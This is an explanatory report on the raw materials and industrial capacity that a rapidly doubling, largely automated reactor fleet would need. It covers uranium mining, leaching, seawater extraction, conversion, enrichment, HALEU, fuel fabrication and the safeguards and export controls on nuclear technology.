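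The decay products of uranium emit gamma rays, so aircraft with detectors can find deposits at the surface. Half a metre of soil or rock hides the signal, so prospectors have to infer what lies deeper from measurements of electrical conductivity, magnetism and gravity. In the Athabasca Basin, Canada's main uranium district, surface exploration could reveal only a quarter of the uranium known by 2005.

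Only drilling can show how much uranium a site holds. American companies drilled 1,824 exploration holes in 2025, plus 3,708 to measure the size and grade of known deposits, according to the American Nuclear Society's *EIA details 2025 gains in U.S. uranium production*. The holes totalled about 700 kilometres in length. Automated rigs could drill many holes at once, but geologists, or the software that replaced them, would still choose many of the drilling locations based on results from earlier holes.

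### Pits, tunnels and wells

When ore lies near the surface, miners blast it loose and haul it out of an open pit. Deeper ore needs shafts, tunnels, ventilation and pumps. Cigar Lake in Canada produced 11% of the world's uranium in 2024, and remote operation is already normal there because the ore is too radioactive for people to work beside. Miners freeze the wet ground, cut the ore with a high-pressure water jet from tunnels below, and pump it away as slurry.

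A mill crushes and grinds the ore, then dissolves the uranium, usually in sulphuric acid. Resin beads or an organic solvent extract the uranium from the liquid. The mill then strips the uranium from the beads or solvent, precipitates it, and dries it to an oxide powder. Nearly all the rock remains as tailings, which contain most of the ore's original radioactivity and need permanent containment.

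More than half of the world's uranium now comes from in situ leaching, which dissolves the uranium underground so that the ore doesn't have to be dug up. Pumps push groundwater mixed with acid or alkali down one set of wells, through the ore, and up another set. The World Nuclear Association's *In-Situ Leach Mining of Uranium* gives the usual spacing between wells as 13 to 60 metres. Acid recovers 70–90% of the uranium, compared with 60–70% for alkali, and costs about half as much to use. However, limestone and gypsum consume acid, so deposits with more than about 2% of these minerals need alkali.

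| Method | Main equipment | Main chemicals |
|---|---|---|
| Open pit and mill | Drills, shovels, haul trucks, crushers, grinding mills, leach tanks | Explosives, sulphuric acid, resin or solvent, ammonia or hydrogen peroxide |
| Underground mine and mill | The same milling plant, plus hoists, fans, pumps and sometimes freezing plant | The same, plus cement to fill the holes |
| Acid leaching in place | Drilling rigs, lined wells, submersible pumps, resin columns | Sulphuric acid, sometimes hydrogen peroxide, resin |
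| Alkaline leaching in place | The same | Carbonate, oxygen or hydrogen peroxide, resin |

Leaching looks like the easiest method to automate, since the wells resemble ordinary water bores and the pumps use only 19 to 33 kilowatt-hours per kilogram of uranium, less than 0.1% of what a reactor generates from it. But it needs many wells. At Stráž, in what is now the Czech Republic, operators drilled 9,340 wells in 5.6 square kilometres and obtained 13,835 tonnes of uranium, about 1.5 tonnes per well, according to the WISE Uranium Project, an information service critical of the industry. The leaching acid contaminated the groundwater, and the cleanup has gone on since the 1990s.

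Leaching also requires permeable sandstone that lies below the water table and between impermeable layers. According to the World Nuclear Association, sandstone deposits hold only about 18% of the world's uranium resources, so a large expansion would still need open-pit and underground mines.

### How acid held back Kazakhstan

Kazakhstan mined 39% of the world's uranium in 2024, nearly all of it by acid leaching. Carbonate in the Kazakh sandstone neutralises much of the acid, so the mines use about 40 kilograms of acid per kilogram of uranium, compared with 7.7 at Australia's Beverley mine in 2007. At 2024 output, that is more than 900,000 tonnes of acid a year.

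A shortage of acid seriously constrained production between 2007 and 2010, and supplies tightened again in the 2020s. In 2022, Kazatomprom, Kazakhstan's state mining company, planned to produce 2,000 to 3,000 tonnes more uranium in 2024 than in 2023. It later revised the plan because of limited acid supplies and late construction at new deposits, as World Nuclear News' *Supply chain issues prompt Kazatomprom to adjust production plans* reported. National output still rose by about 2,200 tonnes in 2024. The acid shortage and construction delays had a larger effect on the company's 2025 production target, which it cut by about 5,000 tonnes, or a sixth. NucNet, a nuclear news agency, attributes the acid shortage to delays in building acid plants, competition from fertiliser makers and trade restrictions.

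Kazatomprom's remedy is a new sulphuric acid plant, originally due to open in 2026. Corporate restructuring and slow approval of the design delayed the opening to 2027, according to The Deep Dive's *Kazatomprom Faces Delay In Production At Sulphuric Acid Plant*. Then the contractor found possible fossils while digging the foundations, and the law required work in that area to stop. The company now expects the plant to start between the third quarter of 2027 and the first quarter of 2028 (World Nuclear News, *'New realities' for Kazatomprom as demand accelerates*). It does not expect the latest delay to affect mining much, and the trade magazine Skillings reports that acid supplies for 2026 looked stable.

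Chemists have known how to make sulphuric acid in bulk for well over a century, and none of the plant's delays came from the process itself. An automated industry could build acid plants before it needed them. It would also need sulphur, much of which is now a by-product of refining oil and gas. If the industry gave up fossil fuels, it would have to get sulphur from metal ores, gypsum or underground deposits, which would require more mines.

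### From discovery to production

Mining companies usually wait at least 10 to 15 years between starting exploration and earning money from a mine.

| Stage | Husab, Namibia (open pit) | Cigar Lake, Canada (underground) |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery | 2008 | 1981 |
| Drilling and studies | 2008–2011 | 1981 to the early 1990s, including test mining |
| Permits | Mining licence in late 2011 | Environmental approval in 1998; construction licence in 2004 |
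| Finance | Chinese state-owned buyer took over in 2012 | Low prices gave the owners little reason to hurry until about 2004 |
| Construction | About four years | 2005–2014, with floods in 2006 and 2008 |
| First production | December 2016 | March 2014 |
| Total | About 9 years | About 33 years |

Drilling and construction took about seven of Husab's nine years. If automation halved both, and permits and finance took no extra time, a similar mine could open three and a half years after discovery. In that time, a fleet that doubled every year would grow elevenfold. Weak demand and permits caused much of the delay at Cigar Lake, but the floods were a physical problem that robots would also have had to solve.

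Leaching can go faster once drillers have mapped a deposit. Most of the uranium from an American well pattern comes out in the first six months, and Australian operators aim to recover 70% within a year. A company can also start with a small field and add wells later.

Industry and government bodies mostly blame institutions for the delays. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Sufficient uranium resources exist* cites cautious investors and lengthy regulation, along with geopolitical and technical difficulties. Fund manager Keith Watson told a London mining conference in 2026 that permits take too long for both mines and reactors (World Nuclear News, *Faster permitting urged for uranium mines*, 2026).

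Uranium mining in the early Cold War supports their view. After the US government guaranteed to buy uranium at set prices, US output rose from about 350 tonnes in 1950 to 13,600 in 1960, doubling roughly every 1.9 years. The industry did this with 1950s equipment, though prospectors were picking the easiest deposits and many mines exposed their workers to dangerous levels of radon gas. World production is growing much more slowly now. The trade publication Mining Technology expects a rise of 10.1% in 2026, which would double output in about seven years if it continued.

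### How poor an ore still pays

Lower-grade ore takes more energy because miners must dig, crush and treat more rock for each tonne of uranium. The table below gives World Nuclear Association figures for three mines. Its last column compares each with the 138,000 gigajoules of electricity that a reactor makes from a tonne of natural uranium.

| Mine | Uranium in ore | Energy used per tonne of uranium | Share of electricity produced |
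|---|---|---|---|
| Beverley, Australia | Leached in place | 221 GJ | 0.16% |
| Ranger, Australia | 0.26% | 322 GJ | 0.23% |
| Rössing, Namibia | 0.020% | 770 GJ | 0.56% |

Rössing's ore contains one-thirteenth as much uranium per tonne as Ranger's, but the mine uses only 2.4 times as much energy per tonne of uranium. Grade alone does not determine energy use, because the Ranger figure includes substantial development work and the amount of waste rock differs between pits.

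For much poorer ores, a cautious assumption is that energy use per tonne of uranium rises in inverse proportion to grade. If the calculation starts from Ranger, mining would take a tenth of the reactor's output at 61 ppm and all of it at about 6 ppm. If it starts from Rössing, those grades fall to 11 ppm and about 1 ppm. The average crust contains 2.8 ppm, which is between the two grades at which mining would use the whole output. Most ordinary rock would do worse than the calculation suggests, because much of its uranium is in minerals that acid dissolves slowly.

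Poor ore is less attractive for a growing fleet, because the energy to mine uranium for a reactor's first core is used before the reactor produces any. If mining takes a tenth of the reactor's output, it uses 13,800 gigajoules per tonne of uranium, or 4.9 petajoules for the 356 tonnes needed for the first core. Building the reactor takes only 3.1 petajoules on the association's figures. The energy payback time would rise from 6 weeks to 15. Ore of 11 to 61 ppm could therefore comfortably sustain an established fleet but would noticeably slow one that was doubling fast.

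### Uranium for a doubling fleet

Suppose the growing industry wanted an average of 18 terawatts of electricity, close to the rate at which the world now uses energy of all kinds. At a capacity factor of 86%, that would take about 21,000 GWe of reactors, 52 times today's capacity and a little under six doublings away. Running them would use

21,000 × 195 ≈ 4.1 million tU a year

Their first cores would need over 7 million more tonnes of uranium, because producing 80 tonnes of fuel enriched to an average of 2.3% uranium-235 takes about 356 tonnes of natural uranium.

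The standard inventory of uranium is the "Red Book", which the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency (NEA) and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) publish together. The latest edition, from September, lists more than 8.1 million tonnes of uranium that miners could recover from identified deposits for less than $260 per kilogram, according to World Nuclear News' *Red Book confident on uranium resources to meet future growth* (2026). Reactors totalling 21,000 GWe would use that up in two years, even if none of it went into the first cores of new reactors.

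The fleet would use up that uranium before it reached 21,000 GWe. If it doubles every D years, each gigawatt added brings with it D/ln 2 gigawatt-years of operation across the fleet during the growth. Total uranium use per gigawatt added is then

356 + 195 × D/ln 2 tonnes

With a doubling time of one year, each GWe added requires 637 tonnes of uranium, so 8.1 million tonnes would support about 12,700 GWe of additions. Slower growth uses more uranium per doubling because the reactors run longer between doublings.

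| Doubling time | Fleet when 8.1 million tU is gone | Doublings | Time from now |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 13,100 GWe | 5.0 | 5 years |
| 2 years | 9,200 GWe | 4.5 | 9 years |
| 5 years | 5,000 GWe | 3.6 | 18 years |

Today's reactors use slightly less uranium than this calculation assumes. *IAEA reports uranium resources adequate to meet growing nuclear fuel demand* (Campbell, 2026) gives 64,500 tonnes a year for 378 GWe, or 171 tonnes per gigawatt. With annual doubling, this lower use would postpone exhaustion of the deposits by only a month. But if uranium had to be mined a year before a reactor used it, the deposits would run out after four years instead of five.

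Mines and existing stocks together would not cover even the fleet's first doubling. The fleet would need 255,000 tonnes of uranium during its first year of doubling. Mines produced 61,924 tonnes in 2024, the most since 2006, and stocks in the United States, the European Union and East Asia came to about 147,000 tonnes at the end of that year. The IAEA also projects a sharp decline in output from existing mines, according to the Times of Oman's *Global nuclear expansion faces uranium supply challenge as existing mines decline* (2026).

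A reactor fleet that doubled every year would need 9.3 million tonnes of uranium a year by the time it reached 21,000 GWe, 150 times what mines produced in 2024. If growth then stopped, demand would drop to 4.1 million tonnes a year. Getting that much from ore like Rössing's would mean processing about 20 billion tonnes of rock a year, more than twice the weight of the coal the world mines. Leaching it with as much acid per tonne of uranium as Kazakhstan uses would take over 160 million tonnes of acid a year, more than half of the world's present production.

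### How far land resources could stretch

Economists object that resource inventories understate what the Earth contains, because companies have little reason to look for ore they will not sell for decades. In the 1970s, the world's copper reserves equalled about 30 years of production. By 1994 production had nearly doubled, and reserves still equalled about 30 years of production at the higher rate. The World Nuclear Association expects uranium to follow the same pattern. The argument is strong for ordinary growth, but it may not hold for much faster growth, because copper miners had about two decades to find the ore for one doubling of production.

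Higher prices would make poorer deposits worth mining. In the previous Red Book, raising the cost limit from $130 to $260 per kilogram increased identified resources only from 5.9 to 7.9 million tonnes. The current long-term price, about $98 per pound of oxide, equals roughly $255 per kilogram of uranium, so most of that additional uranium is already worth mining. Reactor owners could afford much more, because uranium at $1,000 per kilogram would cost 2.6 cents per kilowatt-hour of electricity. Little is known about how much ore such a price would add, because few companies have explored for it.

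Exploration is cheap. Identified resources grew by about 170,000 tonnes between the last two Red Books, while miners removed about 116,000, so exploration and reassessment added about 280,000 tonnes in two years. Over that time, companies and governments spent $1.8 billion on exploration and mine development, or about $6 per kilogram added. Even if the cost per kilogram rose tenfold, finding 4 million tonnes a year would cost about $260 billion, which is large but well below what the world spends on energy. Finding it quickly enough would be harder, since the current rate is about 140,000 tonnes a year.

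The previous Red Book estimated another 7.9 million tonnes of uranium in undiscovered conventional deposits and about 57 million in unconventional sources, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Latest Red Book stresses need for boosts in uranium development* (2025). The table adds these to the identified resources, then adds the uranium in seawater.

| Uranium counted | Running total | Doublings, at one a year | Years of fuel for 21,000 GWe |
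|---|---|---|---|
| Identified | 8.1 million t | 5.0 | 2 |
| Plus undiscovered | 16 million t | 6.0 | 4 |
| Plus unconventional | 73 million t | 8.2 | 18 |
| Plus seawater | about 4 billion t | 14.0 | 1,000 |

Phosphate rock makes up most of the unconventional total. Fertiliser makers have recovered about 20,000 tonnes of uranium from it, including roughly 1,000 tonnes a year in Florida between 1981 and 1992. The world processes about 250 million tonnes of phosphate rock a year. At a typical 100 ppm, that rock contains 25,000 tonnes of uranium, less than 1% of what 21,000 GWe of reactors would use. Mining phosphate for the uranium alone would again require moving tens of billions of tonnes of rock.

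Olympic Dam in Australia holds 17% of all identified uranium resources, according to NEA and IAEA's *Uranium 2024* (2025), but the mine produces uranium as a by-product of copper. To produce uranium much faster, its owner would also have to mine and smelt copper ore much faster, though a growing industry might want the extra copper.

### Uranium from seawater

Seawater contains about 3 milligrams of uranium per cubic metre. An ordinary reactor can make about 400 kilojoules of electricity from that much uranium, while lifting a cubic metre of water by one metre takes 10 kilojoules. If a plant captured a tenth of the uranium, raising the water four metres would use all the electricity the captured uranium could produce. Most designs therefore hang an adsorbent, a material that binds uranium to its surface, in a natural current. The usual adsorbent is plastic fibre with chemical groups called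 amidoximes attached. After some weeks, operators haul it out, wash off the uranium with acid or carbonate solution, and put it back.

In the best-known sea trial, between 1999 and 2001, Japanese researchers hung 350 kilograms of treated fabric off the northern coast of Honshu and collected about a kilogram of uranium over 240 days in the water. The fabric took up roughly half a gram per kilogram in 30 days. Better fibres from American national laboratories later reached 3 to 5 grams per kilogram in about eight weeks, mostly in tanks or channels of filtered seawater. In the open sea, algae and other organisms grow on the fibres and reduce their uptake.

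Cost estimates for extracting uranium from seawater vary widely. Japanese work in 2002 suggested about $300 per kilogram, and American work in 2014 suggested $610. In 2025, researchers at Hunan University in China estimated about $83 for an electrochemical cell with copper electrodes. That would be less than the current price of mined uranium, but the estimate is based on laboratory equipment that has not been exposed to years of corrosion, storms and fouling. Chinese planners aim to have a demonstration plant producing tonnes of uranium by 2035.

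If each kilogram of adsorbent collects 5 grams of uranium per soak, and operators soak it six times a year with no loss of performance, one reactor needs 6,500 tonnes of adsorbent in the water. At that rate, 21,000 GWe needs about 140 million tonnes, a third of the weight of the plastic the world makes in a year. Fabric that performed as poorly as that in the Japanese trial would require five times as much, even with 12 soaks a year.

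Energy use would not rule out extracting uranium from seawater. If making the adsorbent takes roughly 100 gigajoules per tonne, replacing one reactor's adsorbent every year would use about 2.4% of the reactor's output, not counting ships, moorings and washing. Water flow may be a tighter constraint. Supplying 4.1 million tonnes of uranium a year would require removing all the uranium from 43 million cubic metres of seawater per second, more than the Gulf Stream carries past Florida. Realistically, the adsorbent would capture about a tenth of the uranium, so it would need ten times that flow, spread across many currents and coasts. The same amount of uranium could support a far larger fleet of breeder reactors, which would also use most of the uranium-238.

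## Turning uranium into reactor fuel

Mined uranium has to go through conversion, enrichment and fabrication before most reactors can use it. These steps need little energy, about 130 terajoules of heat a year for a 1 GWe reactor by the World Nuclear Association's figures, which equals about 0.5% of the electricity the reactor delivers. The harder problems are that few plants do this work and governments tightly control enrichment.

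### One reactor's fuel for a year

A 1 GWe reactor running on fuel with 3.5% uranium-235 needs about 24 tonnes of enriched uranium a year. The table shows the steps from the mill to that fuel, assuming that the tails, the depleted uranium left over from enrichment, contain 0.25% uranium-235.

| Stage | Product | Uranium content |
|---|---|---|
| Mill | 200 t of oxide concentrate | 169 t |
| Conversion | 250 t of uranium hexafluoride, in 20 large cylinders | 169 t |
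| Enrichment: fuel | 35 t of hexafluoride, in 16 smaller cylinders | 24 t at 3.5% |
| Enrichment: tails | 215 t of hexafluoride | 145 t at 0.25% |
| Fabrication | 27 t of oxide pellets, in about 52 assemblies | 24 t |

The World Nuclear Association estimates that the same fuel requires 195 tonnes of mined uranium, which would be consistent with tails of about 0.32% uranium-235. With tails of 0.25%, a running reactor needs 13% less mined uranium. The association's figure of 356 tonnes for a first core is already based on tails of 0.25%.

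### Conversion and its fluorine

Uranium hexafluoride suits enrichment because it is easy to turn into a gas and because fluorine has only one stable isotope. Any difference in mass between two molecules therefore comes from the uranium.

The World Nuclear Association's *Conversion and Deconversion* describes the usual process. The plant dissolves the concentrate in nitric acid, and an organic solvent separates the uranium from its impurities. Heat turns the purified solution into an oxide, which hydrogen reduces to uranium dioxide. Two reactions then add the fluorine:

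UO₂ + 4HF → UF₄ + 2H₂O

UF₄ + F₂ → UF₆

The fluorine gas in the second reaction also comes from hydrogen fluoride (HF), which the plant splits with electricity. In all, one reactor's yearly uranium takes about 85 tonnes of HF. Making it requires roughly 165 tonnes of fluorspar, the main fluorine mineral, and 210 tonnes of sulphuric acid. The 21,000 GWe fleet considered earlier would need about 3.5 million tonnes of fluorspar a year, more than a third of what the world mines now.

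Most of that fluorine can be recovered. About 86% of it ends up in the tails, and steam and hydrogen can turn them back into oxide and release hydrogen fluoride for reuse. A plant at Tricastin in France has processed more than 300,000 tonnes this way. An established industry would need little new fluorine, although a growing one would have to supply each new reactor's share at least once.

The trade publication NS Energy describes conversion technology as relatively straightforward. New conversion plants cost much less than enrichment plants, and NS Energy identifies complex licensing as the barrier to investment. Malcolm Critchley, who runs the American conversion company ConverDyn, told a 2025 conference that a conversion plant takes much less time to build than a reactor, according to World Nuclear News' *Investment decisions needed to avoid fuel cycle supply gaps*.

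There are still very few conversion plants. In 2020 five companies, in France, China, Canada, Russia and the United States, had a nominal capacity of 62,000 tonnes of uranium a year. The American plant was closed, and the others converted only 31,600 tonnes. The World Nuclear Association counted four suppliers in 2025 and described the market as tight. China's capacity is especially uncertain. The association puts it at 15,000 tonnes, assuming that China builds what its own reactors need, while the WISE Uranium Project's *World Nuclear Fuel Facilities* lists only 3,000 tonnes at Lanzhou. Doubling the world's reactor fleet in a year would take 255,000 tonnes, about four times the nominal capacity of 2020.

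### The arithmetic of enrichment

An enrichment plant splits its feed into two streams without creating or destroying either isotope. Let F, P and W be the masses of feed, product and tails, and let x with the matching subscript be the fraction of uranium-235 in each. Then

F = P + W and F·x_F = P·x_P + W·x_W

Together these give the feed needed per kilogram of product:

F/P = (x_P − x_W)/(x_F − x_W)

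Natural uranium contains 0.711% uranium-235. Producing one kilogram of uranium enriched to 3.5%, with 0.25% uranium-235 remaining in the depleted uranium (the tails), takes (3.5 − 0.25)/(0.711 − 0.25) = 7.05 kilograms of natural uranium. The other 6.05 kilograms become tails.

The effort depends on how far the plant moves each stream from the original mixture. Engineers measure this with a value function,

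V(x) = (2x − 1) ln(x/(1 − x))

which is zero for an even mixture of the two isotopes and rises as the mixture approaches either pure isotope. Separative work is the total value of the two streams that leave the plant minus the value of the feed:

SWU = P·V(x_P) + W·V(x_W) − F·V(x_F)

For one kilogram of fuel, the three values are V(0.035) = 3.08, V(0.0025) = 5.96 and V(0.00711) = 4.87, so

SWU = 3.08 + 6.05 × 5.96 − 7.05 × 4.87 ≈ 4.8

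Producing a year's 24 tonnes of enriched uranium therefore takes about 115,000 SWU. At 50 kilowatt-hours per SWU, this uses 5.8 gigawatt-hours, less than 0.1% of the reactor's output. The first core contains more uranium but at a lower enrichment, and takes about 200,000 SWU. Many reactors now use fuel with more uranium-235, and the World Nuclear Association's *Uranium Enrichment* gives a typical figure of 140,000 SWU a year.

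Operators can save uranium by doing more enrichment. Russian plants normally leave only 0.10% uranium-235 in their tails. At that level, the same fuel needs 21% less natural uranium but 55% more separative work. The extra work would use only another 0.04% of the reactor's electricity. An industry short of uranium would therefore want to leave very little uranium-235 in its tails, provided it could build the additional enrichment capacity.

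### Who enriches uranium

Four companies do more than 95% of the world's enrichment, according to World Nuclear University (2025). Russia's state company Rosatom alone has over 40% of the capacity. The table gives capacity in millions of SWU a year around the end of 2025. Most of the information on expansion plans comes from *Plans to expand the enrichment capacity* (2026), a summary by the International Panel on Fissile Materials (IPFM), a group of independent experts.

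| Company | Capacity | Expansion |
|---|---|---|
| Rosatom (Russia) | 27.1 | No growth expected by 2030 |
| Urenco (Britain, Germany, Netherlands, United States) | 17.2 | 0.7 in New Mexico by 2027; 0.3 in Germany in 2026–27; 1.5 in the Netherlands by 2030; 2.1 more in New Mexico from 2032 to 2036 |
| CNNC (China) | about 10 | To about 15.4 by the end of 2026 |
| Orano (France) | 7.5 | 2.5 in France from 2028; 7.4 planned in Tennessee |
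| Others | 0.4 | Small additions in Japan and Brazil |

China publishes no official figures for its uranium enrichment capacity. *China's Uranium Enrichment Expansion* (Zhang, 2026) estimates the capacity of each plant from satellite images and Chinese sources, and finds that the total has roughly doubled since 2020.

The Western industry is even more concentrated than the table shows, because Urenco and Orano jointly own the company that makes their centrifuges. That company would supply the centrifuges for all 14.5 million SWU of the two companies' planned expansion.

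World enrichment capacity is enough for today's reactors but far too small for a fleet that doubles every year. Each gigawatt added would need 200,000 separative work units (SWU) for its first core, plus about 166,000 for the fuel the fleet uses as it grows. Doubling today's 400 GWe in one year would take 146 million SWU, more than twice what existing enrichment plants can produce in that time. By the time the fleet reached 21,000 GWe, it would use 5.3 billion SWU a year, about 85 times present capacity.

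### What sets the pace of expansion

Urenco builds when customers sign long-term contracts. In June 2026 it announced a new plant in Eunice, New Mexico, where it already runs the only commercial enrichment plant in the United States. A groundbreaking ceremony followed in August. POWER's *America’s Only Commercial Uranium Enricher Is Privately Building a New Plant* reports that the site's licence already allows the extra capacity, and that Urenco has arranged its supply of centrifuges. Even so, the company plans to start construction in 2029, begin production in 2032 and finish in 2036. Installing the centrifuges gradually gives their makers time to increase output.

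Adding centrifuges to an existing building is faster. Urenco started the first of eight new groups at Eunice in May 2025, and the sixth was running by October 2026, according to World Nuclear News' *Milestone for Urenco USA expansion project* (2026).

Other companies must first obtain licences or build factories to make centrifuges. In January 2026 the US Department of Energy awarded $900 million each to Orano, Centrus and the start-up General Matter. Orano applied for a licence for its Tennessee plant in March and should have a decision by the end of April 2027. General Matter applied in September for a plant in Kentucky. The American company Centrus restarted centrifuge manufacturing in December 2025. It shipped its first new machine in October 2026 and expects the first new capacity in 2029 (World Nuclear News' *Centrus ships first centrifuge for Piketon plant expansion* (2026)).

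China builds enrichment plants much faster than Urenco. Builders began a plant at Lanzhou around October 2024 and had apparently finished it by February 2026, and it could start operating by the end of 2026. Zhang (2026), in *China to operate two more large enrichment plants*, estimates its capacity at 1.5 to 2 million SWU a year, enough for about 12 to 15 GWe of reactors. The plant would go from groundbreaking to first operation in a little over two years, while Urenco allows seven years from the start of construction to full capacity for a plant of similar size. The physical work evidently does not need seven years, but China already had a standard design and factories making the centrifuges, and satellite images do not show when those factories began making the machines for Lanzhou.

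If enrichment capacity had to double every year and each plant took two years to build, the industry would need three times as much capacity under construction as in operation. Reactors that take five years to build would need a larger multiple, so enrichment need not be the slowest part of the expansion once centrifuge manufacturing can keep up.

### The HALEU shortage

HALEU, the more highly enriched uranium that many small reactors need, is scarce mainly because very few producers make it. Each kilogram enriched to nearly 20% takes about 42 kilograms of natural uranium and 41 separative work units (SWU). Urenco's planned HALEU plant at Capenhurst in England would produce 27 tonnes a year, which would take roughly 1.1 million SWU if all of it were enriched to nearly 20%. Existing plants already do more than 50 times as much enrichment work each year, but most of them can legally enrich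 only to about 5%.

Higher enrichment requires different licences, stricter security and special transport containers. The Arms Control Association's *U.S., China Expand Uranium Enrichment* (2026) notes that uranium enriched above 5% needs less further work to reach weapons grade, and that American rules for commercial HALEU are still unfinished. Investors hesitate to fund HALEU plants before there are reactors to use the fuel, while reactor developers struggle to find customers until a fuel supply exists.

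The fuel shortage most clearly delayed TerraPower's Natrium reactor in Wyoming. The company had expected to buy the fuel for its first core from Russia, then the only commercial supplier. It gave up that plan after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, and that December it announced that the reactor would start at least two years after its original 2028 target because no other source would be ready in time. For other advanced reactors, the effect of the fuel shortage is harder to separate from the effects of licensing, design work and money.

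American production of HALEU remains tiny. Centrus's demonstration plant in Piketon, Ohio, has 16 centrifuges and can make 900 kilograms a year. From late 2023 to June 2026 it made about 920 kilograms in total. Although the enrichment process already worked, Centrus could not deliver the planned amount in 2024 because the Department of Energy was late in supplying the steel storage cylinders.

Several larger sources should follow. Centrus plans to add 120 centrifuges that would make 6 tonnes a year. General Matter plans to apply in 2027 for permission to make HALEU. Urenco expects its Capenhurst plant to start in 2031 and says its initial 27 tonnes a year could supply up to 30 advanced reactors, or about 900 kilograms each. At that rate, Centrus's demonstration plant could supply one reactor. Radiant has ordered HALEU from Urenco but wants to deliver its first commercial reactors in 2028,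 so it will need another source for at least three years.

Some designs can use less enriched fuel. Aalo's reactors run on ordinary fuel enriched to about 5%. In November 2026, Urenco's New Mexico plant filled its first commercial cylinder of uranium enriched above that level, the first such production in the West (World Nuclear News' *Urenco USA marks first commercial LEU+ production* (2026)). The plant's licence allows enrichment up to 10%. HALEU plants can also use this material as feed, which reduces the amount of enrichment they have to do.

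An automated industry could avoid part of the transport problem by putting enrichment and fuel fabrication on the same site, but it would still need a large increase in enrichment if it relied on small reactors. POWER cites a 2025 study by the Breakthrough Institute, an American research organisation, which estimates that advanced reactors could require 36 to 71 million SWU a year in the United States by 2050. The upper figure exceeds the world's total operating enrichment capacity in 2025.

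### Pellets, tubes and particles

To make fuel pellets, a factory presses uranium dioxide powder into shape and bakes it at about 1,700°C until it is dense and hard. Machines grind the pellets to an exact diameter and stack them in metal tubes. They fill each tube with helium, which helps carry heat from the pellets to the tube wall, and weld the ends shut. A metal frame holds a few hundred tubes at fixed distances so that water can flow between them. One large reactor uses more than five million pellets a year, or about one every six seconds. Automated lines already do much of this work.

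The zirconium in the tubes withstands hot water and absorbs very few neutrons, but its ore normally contains 1–3% hafnium, which absorbs several hundred times as many. Ordinary refining doesn't separate the two metals because they are so similar chemically. Refiners separate them by repeatedly passing the mixture between two liquids, or by distilling their chlorides, and then reduce the zirconium to metal. Only a few companies make zirconium pure enough for reactors, mainly in France, the United States, Russia, China and India. One reactor needs only about 6 tonnes of the alloy a year. A 21,000 GWe fleet would need roughly a fifth of the zirconium in the world's current output of zircon sand, so the separation plants would be a tighter constraint than the ore.

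High-temperature reactors use a different fuel. Manufacturers start with uranium-bearing kernels about half a millimetre across and coat each one with layers of carbon and silicon carbide, which keep the fission products inside. They then press the particles into graphite balls or cylinders. Each ball for China's HTR-PM contains about 12,000 particles, and each of the plant's two reactors holds about 420,000 balls, or about five billion particles. Typical specifications allow only a few defective particles in 100,000. The coating process is easy to automate, but the manufacturer has to control it closely and destroy samples from every batch to check the layers.

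### Why new fuel takes years to qualify

Fuel that fits one reactor rarely fits another, because the assemblies must match the core's dimensions, control rod paths and water flow. Assemblies also swell, bend and corrode in use, and a bent one can block a control rod or jam during refuelling. Before a regulator accepts a new design, the supplier usually has to place a few test assemblies in a working reactor for several years and inspect them afterwards.

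Ukraine's experience shows how long changing fuel suppliers can take. Its reactors are Soviet designs, and most use hexagonal fuel assemblies that once came only from Russia. A programme to develop a Westinghouse alternative began in 2000. Operators loaded six test assemblies into a reactor at the South Ukraine plant in 2005, and larger batches followed in 2010. In 2012, inspectors found that some assemblies had been damaged during refuelling. Ukraine's regulator stopped further loading, Westinghouse strengthened the design, and deliveries resumed in 2015. The reactor that had received the test assemblies first ran on a full core of Westinghouse fuel in 2018, 18 years after the programme began.

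When Russia launched its full-scale invasion in 2022, Ukraine could stop buying Russian fuel for its larger reactors because the replacement was ready. In 2023, Westinghouse delivered fuel for Ukraine's two smaller reactors, which are of a different type, only three years after signing the contract. The company could draw on earlier work on that fuel and on its experience in Ukraine.

Automation can speed up the design, manufacture and inspection of new fuel, but testing the fuel still requires time under neutron irradiation. Special test reactors can deliver several years of exposure in less time, although they do not reproduce every condition in a power reactor. A newly designed microreactor might be delayed for years by the lack of fuel that regulators accept. An industry that copied an existing reactor and its fuel exactly could reuse the existing test results, so it would face this delay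 only when it changed the design.

### What a closed industry would have to reproduce

The table rates how hard each part of the fuel chain would be for an industry with full closure to make.

| Item | Difficulty |
|---|---|
| Hydrogen fluoride, fluorine, nitric acid and solvents | Specialised; chemical companies already make them in bulk |
| Corrosion-resistant vessels, valves and cylinders | Specialised |
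| Centrifuges and the factories that make them | Hard |
| Uranium oxide powder and pellets | Specialised |
| Hafnium-free zirconium and precision tubes | Specialised, with few suppliers to learn from |
| Coated particles | Hard to make consistently; only some reactors need them |
| Test results for the fuel | Slow to obtain, easy to copy |

Centrifuges are the hardest item, partly because their makers keep the technology secret. Japan and Brazil show how slowly an industrial country can proceed. Japan's fuel company planned to install new centrifuges with a capacity of 1.5 million SWU a year at Rokkasho by 2022, but had installed only about 75,000 SWU a year when the World Nuclear Association reported on it. Brazil has enriched uranium since 2009 and hopes to supply all its own power reactors by 2037. Neither country treated the work as urgent, and Japan needed less fuel after the Fukushima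 accident led it to shut down reactors. China, by contrast, raised its capacity from 1.3 million SWU a year in 2010 to about 10 million in 2025, mostly with centrifuges of its own design.

Enrichment requires many centrifuges as well as precise ones. A European centrifuge does 40 to 100 SWU a year, so one large reactor needs roughly 1,200 to 2,900 of them. The 21,000 GWe fleet, while still doubling every year, would need between 50 and 130 million, comparable to the number of vehicles the world makes in a year. The industry would have to learn to make centrifuges well before making so many, and a factory making a thousand times as many as today's factories do would probably work very differently from any that exists.

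### Who may have the technology

Nuclear material and equipment are subject to separate legal controls. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1970, countries without nuclear weapons agree to let the IAEA verify all their nuclear material through checks called safeguards. A government declares how much uranium and plutonium each site holds, and inspectors compare the records with their own measurements. They weigh cylinders, check enrichment levels, seal containers, install cameras and take dust samples that can reveal undeclared work. Full safeguards begin when uranium becomes pure enough for enrichment or fuel manufacture, usually at the conversion plant. Mines and mills have lighter reporting rules.

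Export rules cover the machines. The 48 governments in the Nuclear Suppliers Group agree to require export licences for nuclear equipment and for ordinary industrial goods with nuclear uses, which the group lists publicly. For nuclear equipment, they also ask the receiving government to promise peaceful use, safeguards and physical security, and to obtain consent before passing the goods on. Under the group's guidelines, which are especially strict about enrichment, suppliers should provide enrichment plants, as far as possible, only under conditions that stop the buyer from copying them. Urenco and Rosatom already work this way, and countries that buy shares in Russia's international enrichment centre at Angarsk receive fuel but no access to the technology.

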